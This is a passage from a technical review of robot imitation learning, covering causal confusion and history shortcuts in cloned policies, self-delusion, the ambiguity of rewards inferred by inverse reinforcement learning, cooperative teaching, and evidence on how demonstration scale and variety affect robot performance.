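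Mark and colleagues then trained the network to output the correct number of presses. Its counts became more accurate on new expert recordings, but on the policy's own rollouts their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and task success fell from 56% to 19%. The network had learned to count in smooth expert histories, but its own histories looked different because they included hesitations and missed buttons. There are far more possible histories than single images, so demonstrations cover a much smaller fraction of them.

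Their solution replaces the full history with a few key moments. A general vision-language model monitors the robot and detects events such as marshmallows being successfully dropped into a bowl. On four tasks with a real two-armed robot, policies with key moments succeeded 53.6% of the time on average, compared with 14.4% for policies without memory, 12.8% for those with the full history, and 31.8% for those that also predicted past actions. The full-history policy sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper. However, on a task of swapping mugs, it matched the key-moment policy once it had enough demonstrations.

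Two kinds of test can show directly how a policy uses its past. The first, used by Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, keeps one second of past driving fixed and changes the destination, so that merely continuing the earlier motion is wrong. The second, used in *SimpleMemVLA* (2026), changes the past. The policy receives a video of its own attempt, and when the researchers masked one completed pick-and-place event, its inferred count fell by one, which is strong evidence that it uses the relevant event. On a real robot, the same approach succeeded in 58.3% and 70.0% of trials on two tasks in which the evidence needed to choose the right action disappears before the robot acts. Past actions can be part of that evidence, and *ActMem-VLA* (2026) describes a policy designed to store them so that it can distinguish situations that look the same.

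### A shortcut in the training target

Usually the misleading cue only happens to predict the right action, but *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the cue is part of the training target. A small network, the residual module, adds a correction to each action of a large trained policy, the base model, which is left unchanged. When the robot is about to fail, a person takes over, and the module learns from the difference between the person's action $a_h$ and the action the base model would have taken, $a_b$.

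It seems natural to show the module the action it is supposed to correct. But if $o$ stands for the images and joint positions and $\Delta$ for the module's output, its error is

$$\Delta(a_b, o) - (a_h - a_b) \;=\; \big[a_b + \Delta(a_b, o)\big] - a_h$$

The right-hand side is the error of a policy that predicts the person's whole action from the same inputs. Adding or subtracting $a_b$ turns any solution of one problem into a solution of the other, so the best correction added to the base action is the best clone of the person. Suppose the base model moves the gripper to a height of 10 cm and the person moves it to 12 cm. The target correction is 12 − 10 = +2. The module can get the −10 by copying its input $a_b$ with the sign reversed, but it then has to learn the full 12 from the images, just as it would without a base model.

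More takeovers of the same kind don't change this equivalence, so Guo and colleagues call the shortcut the exact solution of the imitation problem. A large network with plenty of data might still clone the person very well this way. But here a small module has to learn the whole action from a handful of takeovers, in the very situations where a much larger model has already failed.

They withhold the base action from the module, which receives the images, the joint positions, the time and the length of the base model's intended step, but not its direction. The equation alone doesn't prove that this works. If the base model always acts the same way on the same observation, a module that receives only the observation could in principle reconstruct the base action and cancel it anyway. Experiments are needed to test whether preventing the module from copying the action directly is enough of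 an obstacle.

The most direct test was a simulated task of placing a soft thermal pad on a target. The base model, π0.5, an earlier VLA from Physical Intelligence, succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding the residual module raised success to 95.0%, but success fell to 40.0% when the module also received the base model's action as input. In many of those failures, the gripper hovered above the target, moving slightly back and forth until time ran out. This version still averaged more overlap between pad and target than the base model, 50.9% against 39.3%, so the module had learned something about placement.

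People slow down for delicate work, and a module trained on their raw actions learns to move slowly too. Guo and colleagues therefore keep the person's path but use the base model's step length. Without this change, success fell to 77.5%.

A real robot had to push three kinds of plug into a power strip, with ten trials for each. The base model succeeded in 10.0% of trials. Training the residual module on two hours of human takeovers raised this to 53.3%. Retraining the whole base model on the same takeovers gave only 20.0%, and a trial-and-error method with two hours of human data gave 3.3%. The comparison shows that the whole system works well, but the methods differ in many ways, so only the simulated pad test isolates the effect of withholding the base action.

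The module learns while the robot works, and a penalty pulls its corrections towards zero in situations where nobody has taken over. For GPT-6 Astra, a general model that users can't retrain, the researchers instead wrote the robot's positions at the start and end of each takeover into the next prompt. After two or three takeovers for the same failure, that kind of failure had often mostly stopped. In simulated tests with three kinds of base model, the success rate rose by 19 to 36 percentage points.

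### Shortcuts in the picture

The current image alone can contain misleading cues, such as the camera angle. Suppose one laboratory always films people lifting cups from the left, while another always films people opening drawers from the right. A policy trained on both sets of recordings can predict the next movement from the camera angle. If the camera is then moved from left to right, the robot may reach for a drawer when it should lift a cup.

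Guo and colleagues cite several such findings. Xing and colleagues reported in 2025 that general-purpose robot policies base their actions on the camera viewpoint and ignore the instruction. Other groups found that irrelevant objects in the demonstrations mislead policies.

The researchers' choice of tests also suggests that π0.5 relies on the wrong cues. They searched LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated household tasks with deliberate disturbances, for the conditions in which π0.5 did worst. The three tasks they chose all involved a changed camera viewpoint or a changed starting position of the robot. Poor performance under these conditions shows fragility, but it doesn't prove that the robot learned a shortcut, because a new viewpoint also makes it harder to judge where things are. A test could distinguish between these explanations by moving the camera to an angle that accompanied a different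 task in training and checking whether the robot starts that other task.

Codevilla and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem in driving. Their policies reacted better to other cars whose model and colour were common in the training data, although neither should affect when a driver brakes.

### What the robot cannot sense

In the cases so far, the policy's input included the right cue, but sometimes that cue is missing. Suppose the mug is full in some recordings and empty in others, and the camera can't see inside it. People feel the weight as they lift it, then carry a full mug slowly and an empty one quickly. A policy that can't sense weight has to guess how fast to start. Remembering its own movements can then make things worse. In the recordings, a quick start meant an empty mug, so after a quick start the policy predicts more quick movement, even though its own start was only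 a guess.

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this self-delusion and explain it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices correctly learns that the opened box contains the prize. If the model then chooses a box at random and applies the same rule to its own choice, it predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is one half.

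Their second example shows how such an error can survive contrary evidence. There are five slot machines. The best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best machine plays it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Seeing the expert play a machine therefore multiplies the odds that it is the best, compared with any particular other machine, by six. A loss on it divides those odds by three. If the model treats its own play as if it were the expert's, one losing play gives

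$$\frac{0.6}{0.1} \times \frac{0.25}{0.75} = 2$$

So the odds in favour of a machine double each time the model plays it and loses. The correct calculation leaves out the factor for the model's choice, because that choice contains no information about which machine is best. In one run of 20 plays, the uncorrected model chose the same wrong machine 19 times and won five times. With the correction, the model mostly chose the best machine by the end of all three runs that Ortega and colleagues print.

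More demonstrations can't fix this, because the expert's choices do reveal what the expert knows, and more data only teaches the policy that link more accurately. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the policy act, asking an expert who knows the hidden fact what they would have done at that point, and training the policy on the answer. The policy then learns to rely on the results of its actions instead of the actions themselves. Recordings can't supply those answers, because once the policy makes a different choice from the person in the recording, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Another recording that begins with the policy's choice may involve a different mug. In 2021, learning this from recordings alone was still an open problem.

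The problem also disappears if the robot's observations reveal the hidden fact. For the mug, a force sensor in the wrist or a camera above the desk would probably be enough.

### Causal confusion or distribution shift?

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue that the brake light and similar cases are ordinary distribution shift, made worse because the policy's actions feed back into its input. They deny that causality has anything to do with these cases. They point out that the policy in de Haan and colleagues' experiments could observe every relevant variable, so nothing hidden was distorting the link between situation and action.

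In the brake light example, a pedestrian is either present or absent and the dashboard light is either on or off, which gives four combinations. The driver brakes whenever there is a pedestrian, whatever the light does. A policy that learned the right action for all four combinations would drive correctly, even with the dashboard in full view. But the light and the pedestrian disagree only for a moment in the training data, when the driver starts or stops braking. The policy can get those two combinations wrong while barely raising its training error, and then encounter them constantly on the road. With unlimited data covering every combination, and a network able to represent the driver's rule, cloning would learn that rule.

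Some of the evidence fits this reading. In simulations by de Haan and colleagues, some policies that saw the previous action caught up when given many more demonstrations. Spencer and colleagues repeated experiments in which plain cloning had done badly, this time with better optimization and different networks, and report reasonable results. The failed attempt to teach a policy to count button presses also points to missing situations in the data. Codevilla's results don't contradict this, since 100 hours of similar driving may not contain many more examples of cars setting off than 10 hours do.

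The two readings suggest different remedies. If the trouble is a wrong cue, engineers should find and remove it, by masking the dashboard or withholding the base action. If the trouble is distribution shift, they can leave the cue in and change how much each situation counts in training. Spencer and colleagues propose running the policy in a simulator to see where it goes, then giving more weight to the recorded situations it visits often. This requires a good simulator and an expert who at least occasionally visits every situation the policy reaches. If the expert never visits some of them, a person has to label the robot's own attempts. The support for reweighting comes from proofs, because plain cloning already did so well on the standard benchmarks that there was little left to improve.

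In practice, the remedies overlap. Mark and colleagues blame missing coverage, but they fix it by changing the policy's input. The policy sees only a few key moments, so it has fewer situations to learn, and the same demonstrations cover a larger share of them. For the mug that always starts on the left, cropping the laptop out of the image while the robot reaches could work, and so could recording some demonstrations with the mug on the right. Cropping is risky once the robot has to carry coffee around the laptop, so the extra recordings are probably the better choice.

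Spencer and colleagues agree with the other side that a policy can perform poorly, even with unlimited data, if the demonstrator acts on something the policy can't observe. For example, ten thousand more recordings of people carrying mugs would not show the robot which mugs were full.

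## What do demonstrations leave open about what people want?

A force sensor could show the robot which mugs were full, but no sensor can measure why somebody moved the coffee. As long as the tray is there, a policy that copies the movements well works whether the person wanted to clear the desk or keep the coffee away from the electronics. If the tray is missing, someone clearing the desk would take the mug to the kitchen, while someone worried about the electronics might be happy with the windowsill. The robot then needs to know the person's goal, which it can't get from copying their movements.

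Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer what a demonstrator wants. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches, largely by trial and error, for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied the reverse problem of finding the reward function that a given optimal behaviour maximizes. A robot with the right reward function could plan for a desk without a tray, even though nobody demonstrated one.

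Economists use closely related methods, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Denmark has taxed new cars heavily for so long that it is hard to tell directly from past sales what people would buy under a lower tax. Researchers therefore estimated people's preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then used those preferences to predict what people would do at other rates. The largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. A model with 360 million parameters learned from 110 million trips how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance and hills, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

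### Many rewards for the same behaviour

If the reward is zero everywhere, every action is equally good, so any behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell treat the large number of rewards that fit the observed behaviour as a key difficulty. They suggest choosing the one under which that behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out the zero reward, but nothing in the demonstrations supports the preference for wide margins, which comes from the researchers.

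Other alternatives are harder to spot. Let $s$ be the state before an action and $s'$ the state after it. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, a number below 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay, and let $\Phi$ be any function that assigns a credit to each state. Adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward at every step leaves the best policy unchanged. Over a whole attempt, the additions come to

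$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

because each state's credit appears once with a plus sign and, one step later, with a minus sign. Only the credit of the starting state remains, and that is the same for every plan.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, and $\Phi$ is 10 when the mug stands at the edge of the desk and 0 elsewhere. The altered reward adds 9 for moving the mug to the edge but subtracts 1 for each step it stays there. If the mug stays there forever, the discounted subtractions also total 9. The altered reward seems to describe somebody who likes mugs on edges, but the best behaviour under it is exactly the same as under the original.

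Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) work out every reward that fits a given behaviour in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. They assume that people choose better actions more often, with a degree of randomness $\lambda$, and that an observer has watched long enough to know exactly how often a person takes each action in each state. The possible rewards are then

$$f(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$$

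where $\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$ is the average of $v$ over the states that the action may lead to. The function $v$ is the value that the person places on being in each state, counting everything they expect to follow, and any choice of $v$ fits. With 1,000 states and 6 actions, a reward function consists of 6,000 numbers. The behaviour supplies only 5,000, because the six probabilities in each state must add up to one, so 1,000 numbers remain free.

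Setting $v$ to zero leaves the reward $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which is higher for actions the person takes more often. Rawat and Rust call this solution trivial, though it fits the behaviour perfectly. Behaviour cloning learns $\log\pi$, so a good clone contains a reward function that explains the demonstrations as well as any other. This reward function adds no further information about the person's goal.

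This reward fails when an action's result changes. Suppose people slide the mug the last few centimetres onto the tray, and somebody then polishes the desk, so the usual push sends the mug over the edge. A person who wants the mug on the tray would push more gently, but the trivial reward still favours the usual push.

### What extra data can settle

Watching the same people at the polished desk would help. Their choices at one desk mix what they like about an action itself with what they expect from where it leads. Polishing the desk changes where the push leads but not what it feels like to push. Cao and colleagues prove that observing people in two sufficiently different environments is enough to recover the reward up to an added constant, which affects no decision. Observing two people with the same reward but different patience can also be enough. The calculation is sensitive to error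 when the environments are nearly alike, so a second desk that is only slightly shinier would probably help little.

Some randomness in people's choices also helps show what they want. Somebody who always takes the best route goes in front of the laptop whether that route is slightly better or much better. If people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, the frequency of each choice shows how large the difference is. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that such noisy behaviour narrows down the reward more than perfect behaviour does. But this result requires unlimited data and mistakes that follow the assumed formula exactly.

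Skalse and colleagues also show that a learned reward can transfer very badly when it scores each possible outcome of an action separately. Suppose a mug put down on a wobbly tray stays upright half the time and tips over half the time. The decision to put it down depends only on the average reward, which is zero whether the scores are +1 for upright and −1 for tipped or −5 for upright and +5 for tipped. Both rewards therefore fit the demonstrations equally well. On a steady tray, where the mug always stays upright, the first reward favours putting it down and the second strongly discourages it. They prove that the learned reward may be practically anything wherever the new environment behaves differently from the old one.

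Combining different kinds of data reduces the ambiguity only if each kind resolves something the others leave open. According to Skalse and colleagues, most kinds leave similar gaps when all the data come from one environment, so data from several environments look more promising.

### Left of the laptop, or away from it?

In practice, researchers rarely use rewards that assign an unrelated number to every situation. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Abbeel and Ng, treats the reward as a weighted sum of known features. Spilled coffee can then carry the same penalty everywhere, which excludes the odd rewards for the wobbly tray. But the weights are still ambiguous when two features always change together.

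Suppose people also return the mug to the desk after washing it. The laptop stands against a wall on the right, so all the free space is on its left, and everybody puts the mug at the far left end. Let $x$ be the mug's distance to the left of the laptop, negative if it is on the right, and let $d$ be its distance from the laptop in any direction. The reward is

$$R = w_1 x + w_2 d$$

On this desk $x$ and $d$ are equal at every place where the mug could go, so the choices depend only on $w_1 + w_2$. Weights of (1, 0) describe someone who wants the mug on the left, perhaps because they are left-handed, while (0, 1) describes someone who wants it away from the laptop. Suppose somebody moves the laptop, leaving one free spot 10 cm to its left and another 40 cm to its right. The left spot scores higher under the first reward (10 versus −40), but the right spot scores higher under the second (40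 versus 10).

More recordings at the original desk would never distinguish these rewards, but one recording at the rearranged desk might. The problem resembles causal confusion, but it can occur even if the robot perceives everything correctly and copies every movement. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues) describes a version in which a coffee cup always stands beside a bowl. With standard methods, the robot could learn to rely on the bowl, and it then failed to make coffee when somebody took the bowl away. To prevent this, *CIVIL* has people mark the important objects and describe them in words, while *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to work out which features an instruction refers to.

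### Things nobody did

Nobody in the mug recordings picks up the laptop and moves it out of the way. The owner may have forbidden it, or going around the laptop may have been easier.

Suppose the detour takes 2 extra seconds and moving the laptop takes 5, and let $c$ be the person's dislike of touching the laptop, also measured in seconds. People who want to minimize the total go around whenever

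$$2 < 5 + c$$

which means whenever $c$ is greater than −3. The recordings therefore fit someone who would never touch the laptop, someone who doesn't care, and even someone who would mildly enjoy moving it. A hundred more recordings at this desk would give the same inequality. But if the only detour led around a long table and took 60 seconds, and people still took it, then $c$ would have to be greater than 55. Unspoken rules become visible in situations where breaking them would have saved a lot of effort, and those situations are rare in recordings of people doing easy tasks.

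Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a demonstrator always acts optimally, the reward in states it never visits could be practically anything that doesn't make going there worthwhile. The penalty for ruining a laptop could be 10 or 10 million, and the demonstrations would fit both. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends such results to continuous states and actions, such as joint angles, and finds that demonstrations still can't rule out added credits that cancel out or changes to the reward in places where the demonstrator never goes.

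### Goals and mistakes

So far the demonstrators have been perfect, or imperfect in a convenient way. Suppose instead that in one recording the mug tips over and coffee runs under the laptop. Any human viewer would call it an accident. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone does not justify that conclusion.

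They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. The observed behaviour is $\pi = p(R)$. For any reward, there is a planner that produces the observed behaviour, such as one that ignores the reward and always outputs $\pi$. Watching the person in more environments, which helped before, doesn't help here, because the unknown planner could go wrong in those environments too.

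A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward together. Some absurd explanations turn out to be about as short as any explanation can be. One is that people want nothing and just happen to move as they do. According to another, they want each of their movements for its own sake and never think ahead. The sensible explanation also has an opposite. If $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, then

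$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

The two minus signs, one reversing the goal and the other reversing the planning, add almost nothing to the program's length. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether a person wants a dry laptop and plans well, or wants a wet laptop and chooses the actions least likely to get one.

They also argue that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones because it must describe human biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people offer to pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim that the sensible explanation is longer is a conjecture, and the whole argument depends on measuring length in a reasonable programming language. The opposite explanation is a problem even without the conjecture.

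Mistaken beliefs are just as hard to separate from goals. In their poker example, Alice calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think his hand is probably weak. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think his confidence means his hand is strong. The call fits both goals, even though they are opposites. An observer could wait for a round in which Alice knows Bob's cards, but would still have to assume that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

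Most researchers who have replied accept that some assumption is necessary and try to find a good one. The most common assumption, which Cao and colleagues' formula uses, is that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. It handles occasional mistakes well but not repeated ones. Suppose someone misjudges distances and always puts the mug too close to the edge. If the robot assumes that people who like the edge choose it 80% of the time and people who dislike it choose it 20% of the time, each placement multiplies the odds that this person likes the edge by four. Starting from even odds, the robot puts them at about a million to one after ten placements.

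Other researchers model particular errors, such as short-sighted planning or giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and infer them together with the preferences. Still others start from the usual assumption about serious mistakes and adjust the planner to fit how people actually err. Armstrong and Mindermann don't object to these approaches. People judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann recommend finding the smallest set of such assumptions that works.

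Fairly weak assumptions are probably enough for a robot that moves mugs, because hardly anyone disputes that spilling coffee on a laptop is a mistake. The argument matters more where people disagree about what counts as a mistake. If somebody regularly asks for a fifth coffee at midnight and always regrets it in the morning, it isn't obvious whether the request or the regret shows what they want.

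### Teaching and doing

The demonstrators so far have also simply done the task, as if nobody were watching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that this is often a poor way to teach. Somebody who wants a robot to make coffee, for example, should also show it where the spare coffee is and what to do when the pot has been on the hotplate too long. The paper also notes that the robot shouldn't adopt the reward it infers as its own, since it would then want coffee for itself.

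*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes teaching as a game in which the person and the robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. In one example, they make paperclips, each worth $\theta$ to the person, and staples, each worth $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1. The robot initially treats every value of $\theta$ as equally likely. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

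Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so the person likes staples very slightly better. If they ignored the robot, they would make two staples. The robot would conclude that the person prefers staples, possibly by a lot, and would make 90 of them.

| The person makes | Worth | The robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| one of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

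By giving up 0.02, the person gains more than 4. In general, making two staples leads to a total of $92(1-\theta)$, and making one of each leads to 51. These totals are equal at $\theta = 41/92$, and the same calculation for two paperclips gives $51/92$. Between those values, about 0.45 and 0.55, the person should make one of each, whereas the lone expert would do so only at exactly 0.5. The best teaching can therefore differ from the best work, though the difference here is small, since teaching raises the total only from 69 to about 69.3 when averaged over all values of $\theta$.

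Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested the idea in a simulated grid world, where a program played the person. In their example, an expert demonstration went straight to the most rewarding area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. An instructive demonstration visited both rewarding areas. Across 500 randomly chosen rewards, the robot lost less reward after instructive demonstrations than after expert ones. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later solved larger games of this kind without assuming a perfectly rational person. In those solutions too, the person teaches and the robot interprets the person's actions as teaching.

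Real people may teach less cleverly than these programs, but they do sometimes exaggerate to help a learner. Someone might carry the mug in a much wider arc than necessary to show that it must stay away from the laptop. A robot that infers goals could learn that rule from the demonstration, whereas a cloned policy would learn to carry mugs in the same wide arc.

### Does a robot need to know the goal?

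An engineer could reply that a household robot needs to act competently on familiar desks, and that it can do so without any theory of its owner's goals. ALOHA, for example, opened condiment cups without one. A mathematical result from Skalse and colleagues partly supports this view. For most kinds of data, the remaining ambiguity doesn't matter if the robot only has to find the best policy for the environment where people collected the data, because all the rewards that fit the data lead to good behaviour there.

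Copying even has an advantage with unspoken rules. As long as a cloned policy stays close to its demonstrations, it won't pick up the laptop, because nobody did. A robot that maximizes an inferred reward chooses among all the actions its arm can perform, including those whose reward the recordings don't determine. If it wrongly infers $c = 0$, it will move the laptop whenever a detour would take longer than 5 seconds. So a robot that does the same few jobs in the same room, with somebody nearby to handle exceptions, may well be better off copying.

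The reply fails when the robot has to do something its teachers didn't. In the office example, the robot can't copy the person because it has no way to make just two staples. The same problem arises if a tray is missing, the desk has just been polished, or a small copying error takes the mug somewhere unfamiliar. Copying also gives no reason to leave out a demonstrator's mistakes, or to treat two users differently when they move the mug in the same way for different reasons.

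Even in these cases, the robot only needs to narrow down the reward until all the remaining candidates lead to the same action. If the laptop blocks the only route to the tray, the robot should move the mug if $c$ is zero and leave it where it is if $c$ is 1,000. A robot that considers both candidates can detect the disagreement and ask the owner, who could settle it with a sentence or by choosing the better of two attempts. A cloned policy has no candidate goals to compare, so it outputs a movement here as it would anywhere else.

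## Can more demonstrations remove these limits?

Many of the failures described so far happened because something was missing from the recordings. The mug never stood to the right of the laptop and never slipped, and the tray was always there. An obvious response is to record much more. Language models improved greatly when companies trained larger models on more text, and robotics companies now collect hundreds of thousands of hours of data, hoping that robots will improve the same way.

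### The case for scale

Vedder argues in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that robots will follow the path of language models, which he divides into three stages. Companies first trained ever larger models to predict text from the web. Almost every page contained something new, so the models could not rely on memorization. Next, companies filtered the text and paid people to write better examples. Models now practise on tasks such as mathematics problems, where the score depends on the final answer, and this practice takes up most of the computing.

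Vedder places robotics between the first two stages. He points to GPT-6 Astra, which he describes as the first public vision-language model trained on both first-person human video and teleoperation data. It can control robots on basic tasks without further training.

But Vedder expects large-scale imitation to be only the first stage of training. Robotics has no equivalent of the web to start from, and imitation alone left language models with causal confusion and self-delusion. Chat models treated their own earlier wrong answers as evidence that those answers were right. He credits practice with removing most of this behaviour. For robots, he has "a high degree of confidence" in copying real scenes into a conventional physics simulator, practising there, and moving the result back to the real robot.

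### One demonstration as a prompt

The most impressive recent evidence that scale helps comes from robots that take on a new task after one demonstration. The demonstration goes into the model's input, like an example in a chatbot's prompt, and the weights stay the same.

Patel, Pekarek and colleagues (2026), in *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?*, built an open version of this, the Behavior Prompting Policy. During training, one demonstration serves as the prompt, and the policy learns to reproduce the actions in other demonstrations of the same task, where the objects lie in different places. Copying the prompt exactly would give the wrong movements, so the policy has to use the prompt to identify the task and adapt the movements to the new layout.

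The network divides the prompt into chunks, typically one second long, that each contain an image and the actions that follow it. At every moment, it gives the most weight to the chunks that best match the current camera image. In a simulated drawing task, this weight moved steadily through the prompt as the drawing progressed. When the researchers restored the canvas to an earlier state, the weight jumped back from chunk 11 to chunk 7 and then moved forward again. The policy's error on drawings absent from the training data was 80.7% lower than that of a policy given only a picture of the finished drawing.

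Companies have tried the same idea with far more data. Skild AI's *Introducing S1* (2026) describes a model trained on tasks specified only by a demonstration, which may come from another room, another camera angle or another body. In one example, employees started recording a person potting a plant at 9:16 p.m., and the robot began the task at 9:27 p.m.

Skild AI also compared prompting by demonstration with prompting by language. It trained both kinds of policy on the same data with the same amount of compute, and the architectures differed only in how they took in the prompt. With 1,000 hours of data, language worked better on familiar tasks, with a success rate of 53% against 43% for demonstration. With 100,000 hours, the success rate on unfamiliar tasks was 9% for language and 66% for demonstration. The language policy needed about 380 training demonstrations of a new task to match 66%,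 and reached 86% with 2,000.

These percentages count steps, not whole tasks. A person repaired each failure so that the robot could attempt the next step. If steps failed independently and nobody helped, a robot that succeeded at 66% of steps would complete ten in a row less than 2% of the time. At 86%, it would do so about 22% of the time. S1 has completed tasks lasting up to ten minutes, so its failures must be spread unevenly, but the averages don't measure how often it finishes a job alone.

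Another company, Generalist, found that its model had this ability without being trained for it. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (2026) reports that the model had trained for eight months on continuous stretches of physical activity. Given one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, it averaged 59% success across ten short tasks, such as unzipping a pouch. Success rose to 83% after ten small training updates on five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations.

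Those ten updates changed the weights by less than 0.15%. Generalist compares such light training to reminding the model of something it nearly knows. Most of the learning happened earlier. According to Remix Reality's *GEN-1 Foundation Model Boosts Robot Reliability and Speed* (2026), the preceding model had already trained on more than 500,000 hours of data. Generalist also found that skills learned from a prompt were more brittle than those learned by retraining.

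A single demonstration doesn't help every kind of model. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) cites a study in which one demonstration brought no overall gain when a language model chose the robot's actions directly.

### Repeating one task

The company reports don't separate the effects of more hours, more tasks and better engineering. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) varied the number of demonstrations of a single task, using a robot arm built from a few hundred dollars of parts. The robot had to put a green ball in a basket and leave two red balls alone. One person recorded 225 demonstrations, and Cowling trained four kinds of policy on sets of 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 of them. Each larger set contained all the smaller ones. Cowling tested every trained model on the same ten arrangements of the balls, with 30 seconds for each. Including side experiments,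 the study has 1,340 scored attempts.

| Successes by number of demonstrations | 12 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 1 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 18 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| π0.5 | 16 of 40 | 28 of 40 | 27 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
| SmolVLA | 2 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 21 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 25 of 50 | 6 of 30 | 12 of 30 |

ACT, the chunk-predicting policy from the ALOHA project, had no earlier robot training. With 12 demonstrations, it usually closed the gripper beside the ball. With 25 or 50, it generally reached the ball but often lost it. With 100, it reached the ball in 59 of 60 attempts, which included some extra arrangements, and delivered nearly every ball it picked up.

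π0.5 had already trained on many robots, and this gave it a large lead when demonstrations were scarce. From 25 demonstrations onwards, it almost always reached the ball, but its grip failed too often for success to rise much above 70%.

Cowling warns against reading the flat parts of the table as ceilings. Each kind of policy trained for a fixed number of steps, so a model with twice as many demonstrations trained on each one half as often. With 200 demonstrations, π0.5 trained on each image only about twice. The scores are also noisy. When Cowling tested the same model twice on the ten arrangements, the results differed by two successes on average. The comparison still clearly shows that π0.5 did better than ACT with few demonstrations, and that ACT needed somewhere between 50 and 100 to learn the task.

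The training method also mattered a lot. In the table, π0.5 succeeded in 130 of 200 attempts when all the weights of its action expert, the part that generates movements, were retrained. A method that used less compute and adjusted only 0.07% of the model's weights succeeded in 4 of 110, and more demonstrations did not solve the problem.

The skill of the demonstrator also matters. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured how many extra demonstrations make up for less skill. On a simulated task with a 25-second limit, policies trained on weaker operators' demonstrations needed 1.55 times as many to match policies trained on better operators' demonstrations. With a 100-second limit, they needed 1.11 times as many. The weaker operators were mainly slower, and the policies copied their slowness.

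### Variety instead of repetition

All ten of Cowling's test arrangements lay within the area that the demonstrations covered. A household robot also has to deal with objects and rooms that weren't in its demonstrations. Cowling cites *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), which found that performance in new settings follows an approximate power law in the number of training environments and objects. The variety of environments and objects mattered more than the number of demonstrations for each one.

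Under a power law, each doubling of the data gives the same proportional improvement, so later improvements require much more data. Suppose every doubling of the number of homes in the data cuts the failure rate by a fifth. Going from 20% failures to 2% would then take a little over ten doublings, or nearly 1,300 times as many homes. The real rate depends on the task, but good early progress doesn't guarantee a reliable robot soon.

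In *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of variety by spreading 150 demonstrations over 10, 30 or 50 tasks. A policy trained by ordinary behavior cloning improved as the number of tasks rose, even though each task had fewer demonstrations. With 150 demonstrations spread over 50 tasks, it did about as well as with 600 spread over 12. The two sets of tasks involved different movements, so this isn't an exact fourfold reduction in the demonstrations needed.

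They also built MT3, a method that reuses recorded demonstrations instead of training a network to produce the movements. It searches the stored demonstrations for one with a matching description and an object of similar shape and position. It then works out how the new object is placed, moves the gripper to the corresponding starting point and replays the recorded motion. In the controlled tests, MT3 with three demonstrations per task beat every other method given 50. These tests and the cloning experiments together took 3,450 real-world attempts.

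The researchers then spent 17 hours recording 1,000 tasks once each. MT3 succeeded in 78.25% of attempts on those tasks and 68% on 100 tasks with new objects. It did worse on precise jobs such as inserting a plug, because it can't correct an error once the replay has begun. It also can't blend two demonstrations when the right movement lies between them. The cloned policy improved faster than MT3 between 10 and 50 demonstrations per task, so Dreczkowski and colleagues expect it to overtake MT3 eventually, but it did not within the range they tested.

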